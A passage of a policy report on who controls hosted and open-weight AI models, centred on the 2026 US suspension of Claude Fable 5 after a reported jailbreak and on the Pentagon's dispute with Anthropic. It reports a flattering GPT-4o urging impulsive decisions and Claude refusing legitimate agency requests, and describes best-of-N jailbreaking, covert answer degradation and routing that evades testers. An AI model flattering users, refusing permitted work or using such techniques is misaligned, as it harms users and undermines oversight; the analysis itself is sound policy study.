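Deciding what to shut off is harder. One model may exist in several versions, at several resellers, inside thousands of applications and in the developer's own research. For example, it would be unclear whether an order to shut down Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, which has the same weights. An order that named only the public product would leave the research copies running.

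The test for using the power is also loose in places. Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* summarises a loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Read broadly, that could include the flattering version of GPT-4o, which urged people towards impulsive decisions though OpenAI did not intend it to. The proportionality requirement would probably rule out a shutdown in that case, since OpenAI was already restoring the old version. But officials would be the first to judge what was proportionate, and customers would lose service in the meantime.

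### What the threat of a shutdown can achieve

Switching off a model is a clumsy way for a government to silence a critic. The critic loses the model, but so do the government's supporters and everyone using it to write code or check homework. The outage is obvious, people demand an explanation, and the critic can use a different model. The government would do better to use a filter to suppress a subject or a cutoff to punish an individual.

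The threat of a shutdown can still put pressure on large groups. If most banks in a country ran their fraud checks on one hosted model, their government would have a strong reason to make concessions to anyone who could plausibly switch it off. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year would lose about $27 million for each day of the shutdown. A foreign government that could order the shutdown would lose none of that revenue directly, so its threat would be easier to believe. The US order that interrupted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a government can cause such an outage.

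A government could also threaten to suspend a developer's model unless the developer changes the model's answers on a political subject or hands over records about its users. The developer could then change the answers through a patch or filter that few people would notice. The model would stay online, so the public would have no outage to complain about.

A shutdown is more selective when the model has fewer users or its users are more alike. Ending service of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, would affect a known group of security teams and almost nobody else. Shutting down a model built for one country's civil service or one industry would be similarly selective. Users of a widely shared model have some protection because a shutdown would also cut off many other people.

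## How the controls depend on one another: the Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut the model down for everyone. The model came back nearly three weeks later with a new filter, which doesn't identify users' nationality.

### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

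Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers got the model to point out vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon reported this to Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary.

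On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to Axios's source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Export law treats letting a foreigner use controlled technology as exporting it, even inside the United States, so the requirement covered foreign students in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone but kept its older models running.

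Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for models people use over the internet. Anthropic complied within five hours, taking the models offline before any court could consider whether the letter was legal.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A host can guess a user's country from an internet address or a payment card, but neither proves citizenship. Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that such controls can extend to foreign nationals who reach a model indirectly, through their employer's software. The engineer with the broken login script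 has no account with the host, so the company behind her coding assistant would have had to check the nationality of its own users.

Anthropic can easily cut off a single customer when it knows who that customer is. Several weeks earlier, according to Herrera and Nolan's source close to Anthropic, the government had asked Anthropic to end one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so. But Anthropic knew its Mythos customers as organisations, and many of them presumably had foreign staff, which would explain why it took Mythos 5 offline too.

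The suspension was a mild test of how much damage a shutdown does. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The most exposed customers were probably those whose software switched to the newest model automatically.

### Whether Anthropic refused to patch

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined to do either. He said the administration then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He argued that a bypass that lets people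 operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. He also denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

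The claim that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 is fairly well supported, since officials said so separately to Axios and Politico. The claim that it refused to patch the model rests on Sacks and unnamed officials, and neither of Anthropic's two posts addresses it directly. Anthropic certainly thought the jailbreak was minor. A 90-minute deadline was also too short for the kind of patch that eventually settled the matter, which required training a new classifier. Sangfor's automated system takes 16 to 24 hours to retrain its filter. Anthropic could have lowered the threshold on its existing filter much faster, but the filter would then have refused many more harmless requests.

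Officials gave other reasons for the order too. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

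Each reason called for a different response. A filter could block the jailbreak, but removing a Chinese group from Mythos would require a user cutoff, and no change to the model would make government networks safer. A developer facing all three at once cannot tell which control it must use to get the suspension lifted.

### Reproducing the exploit

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit.

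Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in restoring its product, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They pointed out that other models could find such flaws too.

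The tests show that the answers Amazon obtained were of little use to an attacker, but not whether the same jailbreak could have extracted more from Fable 5, which shares its weights with a far more dangerous model. Here Anthropic relied on its judgement that the jailbreak was narrow. It also said that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

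### A filter ends the shutdown

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government could approve these users by name, but it couldn't do that for a model open to the public, and for Fable 5 it accepted a filter instead. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

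Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic didn't give a figure. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and blocks on basic biology questions.

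If Anthropic's tests are right, the patch kept attackers from something they could have got from a cheaper model. Its main benefit was to give the government grounds for lifting the order, and it also wrongly flagged ordinary programmers' requests.

Besides offering the patch, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, threat reports before publication, and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued existing work, and it isn't clear how much of it the government demanded. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with US interests.

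### Why filters and bans need stored logs

Anthropic introduced 30-day storage of prompts and answers with Fable 5. The change affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that it overrode their existing contracts for any traffic to the new models. It made no difference to individual consumers, because Anthropic's apps already stored their conversations.

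According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps logs because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. A filter that checks each message separately cannot detect the repetition. A host that keeps the messages can find the near-identical requests, ban the account, and use the successful prompts to retrain the filter.

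Anthropic had expected from the start that some jailbreaks would work. It said in its June statement that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them narrow or expensive and to use monitoring to catch the ones that worked. Under that plan, the filter, the bans and the patches all depend on the same logs. A developer that gave up monitoring could still run a filter, but would be slower to learn when it had failed.

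Staff can't read the logged conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one in controlled cases, such as when software has flagged it. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. It deletes the conversation data after 30 days unless software has flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Banks and other regulated businesses objected, and in September 2026 Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative. A customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the logs. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

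Eligible customers can use Fable models without any storage until the new system is ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's filters and enforcement systems still apply to these customers, and that it may withdraw the arrangement. The default is still thirty days of storage, including for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list on 9 November.

Storing logs with the customer works well for a bank whose employee has lost a password. It would work badly for a front company that resells access to banned users, because any warning of misuse would go to the people responsible. Anthropic therefore has to know a customer well before it can safely let them hold the logs. Knowing more about who people are lets it keep fewer records of what they type.

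### Identity checks since June

Anthropic was already checking some users' identities before the order. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had begun asking for identity documents "for a few use cases" and might also ask for a live selfie. The identity-checking company Persona carries out the checks.

On 22 June, while the models were still suspended, SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) described a new policy, effective 8 July, that allowed Anthropic to ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template (a set of measurements of the face). A spokesperson said this applied only to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, as a way for them to appeal. By August, Anthropic was also verifying organisations.

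These checks don't verify every user's nationality. If Anthropic received the same order tomorrow, it would probably have to suspend a public model for everyone again, unless it had time to demand documents from all its users first.

Anthropic may still have started to use nationality in individual cases. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* collected complaints from people who said Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they submitted Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and another appeared to be in Russia, where it doesn't. But UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions people who passed the check with Russian driving licences. The complaints come from social media, and the reasons for the blocks are unknown.

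If Anthropic could sort its users by nationality, a future order might do less damage overall but more to the people it targeted. In June, American companies lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, which gave them a reason to want the order lifted. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign users, its US customers would have kept the model and might have cared less how long the others had to wait.

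### Which power can imitate which

In June, a cutoff turned into a shutdown. There are several other ways a developer could use one power to get the effect of another, as the table shows.

| Power it uses | To get the effect of a filter | To get the effect of a cutoff | To get the effect of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Retrain the model to avoid a subject | Make answers worse for requests that show signs of a chosen user | Replace the model with one that refuses everything |
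| Content filtering | Direct use | Block a language or a company name that mainly one group uses | Block every request |
| User cutoff | Ban people who raise a subject | Direct use | Block every account |
| Global shutdown | Restart only after the developer has added a filter | Restart only for approved users | Direct use |

Patching is the most flexible control because it covers any change to the model or the software around it. Suppose the company that makes the engineer's coding assistant has annoyed the host. The assistant's system prompt contains the product's name, so the host could train its model to write slightly worse code whenever that name appears. The company would keep its account and be billed as usual, and the engineer would conclude that the assistant wasn't very good. Anthropic's abandoned plan to secretly weaken answers targeted a topic, but a developer could use the same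 methods against a customer.

A cutoff can also work as a filter if the host monitors what people ask. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, but it was worried about their research. If a host banned everyone who asked about a certain protest, other users would soon stop asking, and the host would not need to block any messages.

The law and contracts often don't distinguish these powers. An article on the legal site Mondaq defines a kill switch as any technical means of preventing access to technology. It quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a customer's access to "any portion or all of the Services" if the law prohibits Anthropic from providing them, without liability for the customer's losses.

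A shutdown is the least flexible power. Switching a model off for everybody and later restoring it unchanged for everybody doesn't single out any person or subject. But a restart can be partial or conditional. When the government let Mythos 5 return to selected US organisations, everyone still waiting was in effect under a user cutoff. The return of Fable 5 depended on a new classifier, so the suspension also put pressure on the developer to add a filter. Whoever controls the conditions for restarting a model can use a shutdown to obtain almost any change the developer is able to make.

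A developer could promise to restart a model for everyone at the same time, but this would sometimes be harmful. After a real emergency, it might be sensible to restore access for hospitals and security teams first, while engineers check that the repair worked. The promise would also need to cover replacements, because a developer that ends one model and moves all its users to another has patched the service, whatever it calls the change. OpenAI did this when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

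### Giving up one power while keeping patching

A developer that promised never to cut off a country, but kept an unrestricted right to patch, could patch its service to send that country's requests to a much weaker model. The company could say it had kept its word because no account would be closed. To mean much, the promise would have to describe what users receive, for example that everyone who requests a model gets the same version with the same filters. That would restrict the developer's patches as well as its cutoffs.

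Giving up the direct power to block accounts still makes some difference. One person can block an account in a few seconds, while retraining a model to treat one customer badly takes longer and needs more people, any of whom might object or reveal it. Outsiders might also detect the change in the weights with tests like those of Chauvin and colleagues. A routing rule is quicker to write than retraining a model and harder to detect, because testers would see normal answers unless the rule applied to their account.

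Giving up only the visible power is risky, because a developer that can no longer close accounts but can still patch in secret may be tempted to use a method its target can't see.

Patching a model can't reveal which passport a user holds, although a developer could use the model to guess at nationality from language or spelling. A developer that collects no identity documents has therefore given up precise cutoffs by nationality more firmly than one that collects them and promises not to use them. The first developer could start asking for documents later, but that would take time and users would notice.

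That protection has a drawback, which Anthropic's customers experienced in June when they all lost access to the model because of an order about foreign nationals.

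## Deployments that keep some controls and give up others

A developer can break a promise not to use a power. Putting the model on someone else's computers is a firmer way to give up a power, because the developer may then have no means of using it. The table compares what the developer can still do under five common arrangements.

| Deployment | Patching | User cutoff | Content filtering | Global shutdown | Monitoring |
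|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | At any time, for everyone | Any account | Every request and answer | Yes, for this service | Live, and from stored logs |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Supplies new versions, which the provider offers on its own schedule | Mostly by asking the provider | Shared with the provider | Only if the provider removes the model | As much as the contract allows |
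| Service without stored logs | At any time, with fewer examples to learn from | Any account, with less evidence | Every request and answer | Yes, for this service | Live only |
| Copy inside a customer's isolated network | Offers new versions, which the customer can decline | Can refuse to supply new versions | Refusals trained into the weights | No | No |
| Open weights | Publishes new versions, which users can ignore | Licence terms | Training that users can undo | Can remove its own download page | No |

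On its own service, the developer has every power, although a global shutdown there doesn't reach copies at resellers.

A cloud provider that resells the model takes over some of the developer's powers. The provider opens the accounts and collects the payments, so the developer usually needs its help to cut off a particular customer. Either company can supply content filters, and on Azure, Microsoft does. The provider also decides when to offer a new version and when to retire an old one.

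A service without stored logs runs on the same computers as the ordinary service, so the developer can still filter messages, close accounts and shut the service down. But the developer can't look back through old requests, so it has less information when deciding whom to ban and how to update its filters. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an intermediate arrangement in which customers hold the logs.

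An isolated network has no open connection to the internet. The developer delivers the weights, and the customer or a contractor runs them. The developer then can't see requests, close an account or stop the model. The developer can still offer a new version, which the customer may decline, or refuse to supply one. Refusals trained into the model come with the weights, but a separate filter works only if the customer installs it and leaves it on.

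When a developer releases a model's weights, it doesn't know who all the users are. It can still publish corrections and write a licence, and its training stays in the weights until somebody changes them.

When the model moves to someone else's computers, most of the powers pass to whoever runs those computers. If the company behind the engineer's coding assistant replaced its hosted model with an open-weight one on its own servers, the original developer could no longer cut the company off. But the company could now filter the engineer's questions, close her account or change the model overnight, so she would be no more independent than before.

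### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

The best-documented isolated deployment is Claude on the US military's classified networks, because Anthropic and the government argued in two courts about who controlled it. According to Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment*, Anthropic partnered in November 2024 with Amazon's cloud business and the defence software company Palantir to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. In March 2025 the military began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an agent, and was not connected to weapons.

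The dispute began when the Pentagon sought terms that would let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

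In April Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not see how the military used the models it had delivered, that it could not control them, and that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* described the 96-page filing as an attempt to disprove the government's main accusation.

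Judge Rita Lin, who heard the other case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set out the technical details in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's part ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or the main contractor. After that, it could not open, alter or shut down the running copy, or see what people typed. It also could not make small updates, because updating Claude, unlike ordinary software, means training a new model that completely replaces the old one.

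Before a new model went into use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested its security and behaviour. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic responded to their feedback but didn't run or supervise the tests. So the military in effect had a pinned version and decided when to unpin it. A small monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score and recorded it, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't block anything.

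Much of this comes from a declaration that Anthropic submitted in its own defence. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence against it, and that government lawyers had relied on the declaration's description of the testing.

### What Anthropic still controlled

Anthropic still had its contract. Its policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned the two uses in dispute. The company had no technical means of enforcing the bans, and because it couldn't see the prompts, it probably wouldn't have learned of a violation unless somebody told it. But a contract has some force against a large organisation with lawyers, and against a contractor such as Palantir that has its own agreement with Anthropic to protect. The Pentagon evidently thought the terms mattered, since it spent months trying to remove them.

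Claude's trained refusals came with the model too. They are hard to remove quickly, even if both sides want to, because Anthropic would have to train another model and the Pentagon would have to test it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, but a replacement first has to pass security reviews, and staff have to learn its particular mistakes.

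The courts heard that in 2025 Claude had declined some requests from another agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. That version has live safeguards as well as trained refusals, and it isn't clear which caused the problem. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix it. If a filter was the cause, Claude Gov could not have had the same problem, because its monitoring program can't intervene.

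Finally, Anthropic controlled what came next. It would train the next version of Claude, and it could decide not to supply one.

The arrangement gave the Pentagon more protection from a sudden cutoff than other customers had. Windsurf had only a few days' notice, but when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it gave itself six months to remove Claude, and the copies it already had kept working in the meantime.

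### The Pentagon's claim of a veto

In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, which would require access to the running model. On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to do something of the kind. Another declaration he submitted a week later omitted that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers then focused on the possibility that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update, shifting the accusation from keeping a cutoff to keeping the power to patch.

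Hegseth had also accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and Michael's memo claimed that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, according to him, Anthropic's leaders said officials would need to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two bans.

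He also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports in the court record concerned the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

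Anthropic's veto covered two uses and depended on the Pentagon honoring the contract. If Anthropic had refused permission, the software would have kept running, and officials would have had to choose whether to obey the contract or break it. Having to phone a supplier for permission during a war would still be a serious constraint, and the Pentagon had good reason to object.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about a system the military depends on. This fairly describes a contract dispute with an important supplier, but it applies less well to sabotage, which the government had to show in California.

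### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system or maliciously add unwanted functions to it. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. Many suppliers could hide something in an update, and the government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

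On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, two to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority read that phrase to include a supplier with good motives. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

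The majority nevertheless upheld the designation, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version and the Pentagon can't keep one version for ever, or use systems "trapped in amber", as the court put it. A company that trains the model can therefore limit what the military does with it, even if it never touches a running copy. According to another law firm's analysis, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives.

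The majority was right that training is a form of control, but customers can weaken it by testing a new version and rejecting it, an ability Lin emphasised. Ordinary acceptance tests could still miss a change as narrow as the Taiwan censorship that Naseh and colleagues trained into a model. A customer that rejects a suspicious version keeps its old one, which is safe from interference but falls further behind each year.

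These problems affect every supplier. On the majority's reasoning, a developer could hardly avoid the label by giving up technical controls, since all developers train their models. Anthropic differed in having refused a contract term, and the court said the Pentagon had excluded it for that refusal. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and didn't cover a company that openly enforced its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether the reasoning would extend to a cloud company that threatened to end service over unpaid bills.

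Anthropic had given up the remote cutoff, live filtering and monitoring, but still lost in one court because it trained the model and set terms for its use. For a customer worried about dependence, a second supplier protects against that kind of influence better than any further restriction on the first.

The Pentagon can still enforce the supply-chain designation that the appeals court upheld, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to stop dealing with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

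On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

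### What replaces the powers after an open release

The Pentagon was one customer, and it wanted future versions of Claude. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may never need anything else from its developer, so the developer keeps much less influence over that person.

When people have downloaded a model, its developer can't patch their copies and can only publish a corrected version and ask them to install it. If a million people have downloaded the model and 95% of them install the fix, 50,000 faulty copies remain, and anyone who wanted to exploit the fault will have kept one. By contrast, when OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o, nobody using ChatGPT could keep it.

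Nobody can force a bad update on people who run their own copy of a model, so a change like xAI's July 2025 edit to Grok would reach only those who chose to install it. Outsiders can also make repairs the developer wouldn't, as Perplexity did when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove political censorship.

The closest a developer can come to a global shutdown of a downloadable model is to remove it from sites such as Hugging Face. This stops new downloads from the developer's page and makes the model harder for casual users to find. People who already have copies can keep using them and can put the model back online. When the video company Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, copies stayed available elsewhere.

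Removal has more effect on companies that host the model for other people, because they have known addresses and reputations and may stop hosting it if the developer or a court asks them to. But the developer needs some legal grounds for asking. DeepSeek has almost none for R1, because it released the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it.

Developers that release a model's weights use licences in place of user cutoffs. The licence for Meta's Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and it listed forbidden uses. Terms like these can influence a large firm, because its products are public and its lawyers read licences, but they do little to stop a fraudster who works under a false name. A developer that can't monitor use will rarely find out that someone has broken the terms, and even if it does and wins in court, the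 user may still have a copy of the model.

Developers of open-weight models have no good substitute for monitoring. They can count downloads and examine the modified versions that people publish, but they can't see what anyone does with the model in private. Companies that host open-weight models can monitor their own customers and also hold the other powers over them. Someone who uses R1 through such a host therefore has the same reasons to worry about cutoffs and silent changes as someone who uses GPT-5.

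### Filtered training data and tamper resistance

People who download a model can leave out its filters, so any protection against dangerous answers has to be in the weights. Ordinary refusal training is weak protection because a modest amount of further training removes it. Researchers have tried two stronger approaches.

A developer can filter documents about a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several fairly small models from scratch without material that could help with biological weapons. The filtered models performed poorly on that subject and normally on others. Filtering also withstood more than ten times as much further training on the missing material as safeguards added after training did.

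When the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, the filtered models could still use it, so a model connected to a search engine could recover some of what its developer had left out. More capable models might also work out missing facts from related ones, and tests on small models can't rule this out. Filtering suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out papers on particular pathogens without making a model much less useful in general, but most of the knowledge needed to attack a login page is also needed to build one.

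Tamper resistance tries to make safeguards hard to remove without changing the training data. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model to misbehave, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that safeguards built this way survived many simulated attacks. Another group's paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), re-examined such claims and found that small changes to an attack, sometimes only to its random settings, could defeat the safeguards. People who download the model also have years to try attacks that the developer didn't think to test.

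So far, filtering the training data looks like the more dependable of the two, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge instead of uncovering what the model still contains. Neither method lets the developer respond to problems found after release, as updating a hosted filter would.

Both methods also work on subjects that aren't dangerous. A government could require developers to leave every account of a protest out of their training data. The resulting model would have nothing to refuse and no suppressed answers like those outsiders uncovered in R1. Someone could retrain it on the missing accounts, but they would first have to notice that the accounts were missing.

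### Which losses a developer can reverse

A developer that stops storing logs can start again later, though it can't recover the requests it didn't record. A developer that sells its model through a cloud provider can end the arrangement, subject to its contract, and bring customers back to its own service. Both developers lose time or information but keep control of the weights.

An isolated copy is harder to recover. The developer can ask the customer to delete it, and a contract may require this, but the developer can't easily check from outside the network. Encrypting the weights so that they run only in approved software might help. The developer also slowly gains leverage as the copy gets older and the customer starts to want a newer model, but this takes months, so it wouldn't help against a customer that was doing something dangerous this week.

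A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. It can keep later models private, and other models will overtake the published one, but the copies will remain out of its control. The same is true if the weights are stolen. Each isolated deployment adds another place from which someone could steal them, although a classified network is presumably better guarded than most.

Publishing a dangerous model's weights is a worse mistake than withholding a harmless model's, because withholding only delays access, while published weights can't be taken back. Toh and Jain oppose releasing the most capable models for this reason. It is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, but it doesn't establish how long to wait, and a cautious company could use it to postpone a release forever.

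Some users want this permanence. A business with its own copy of a model's weights would still have the model during a suspension like that of Fable 5. A government could make it illegal for the business to use the copy, and a law-abiding business would stop. But the government would have to find each business and enforce the order against it, and the business could challenge the order in court while keeping the model on its servers.

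Before deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer can collect some evidence by running the model as a hosted service. Monitoring would show what people try to do with it and which safeguards fail. These results would understate the risk of publishing, because users of a hosted model can't retrain it. The developer would also need to have its own staff retrain a copy for harmful purposes and see how far they got before it released the weights.

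## Keeping a control while limiting how it can be used

A developer may need to keep patching its model but also want to assure users that it can't secretly use a patch against one of them. Apple has built a service that limits both patching and monitoring in this way. Limits on filters and shutdowns depend more on published rules and on who can operate them.

### A public log of every version

An iPhone handles simple AI tasks itself and sends harder ones, such as summarising an email, to Private Cloud Compute, a service Apple announced in June 2024. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company wanted researchers to be able to confirm that its servers run the same software they have inspected.

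The check uses a measurement, a short code calculated from a piece of software. Changing any part of the software changes the code. Apple adds the measurement of every release to a public log, and removing an entry would leave a trace. Before a phone sends a request, the server has to supply an attestation, a statement that gives the measurement of the software the server is running and is signed with a key inside the server's hardware. The phone sends the request only if that measurement is in the log, and encrypts it so that only servers the phone has checked can read it.

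Suppose Apple wanted to keep copies of one journalist's messages. An ordinary host could run altered software on a single server and route her requests there. Her iPhone would not send requests to that server unless Apple had put the altered version in the log, where researchers could find it. Apple could still log both versions and route her requests to the altered one, so it also removes the information it would need to pick her out. Her requests pass through another company's relay, which hides her internet address, and the equipment that assigns requests to servers receives nothing that identifies her.

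A log doesn't need to slow patches down. Apple can list a release as soon as it is ready and has up to 90 days to publish the software itself. Outsiders learn immediately that something has changed, but may have to wait three months to examine it. A fault that lasted 16 hours, like Grok's in July 2025, would have ended well before then.

### What outsiders can't learn from the log

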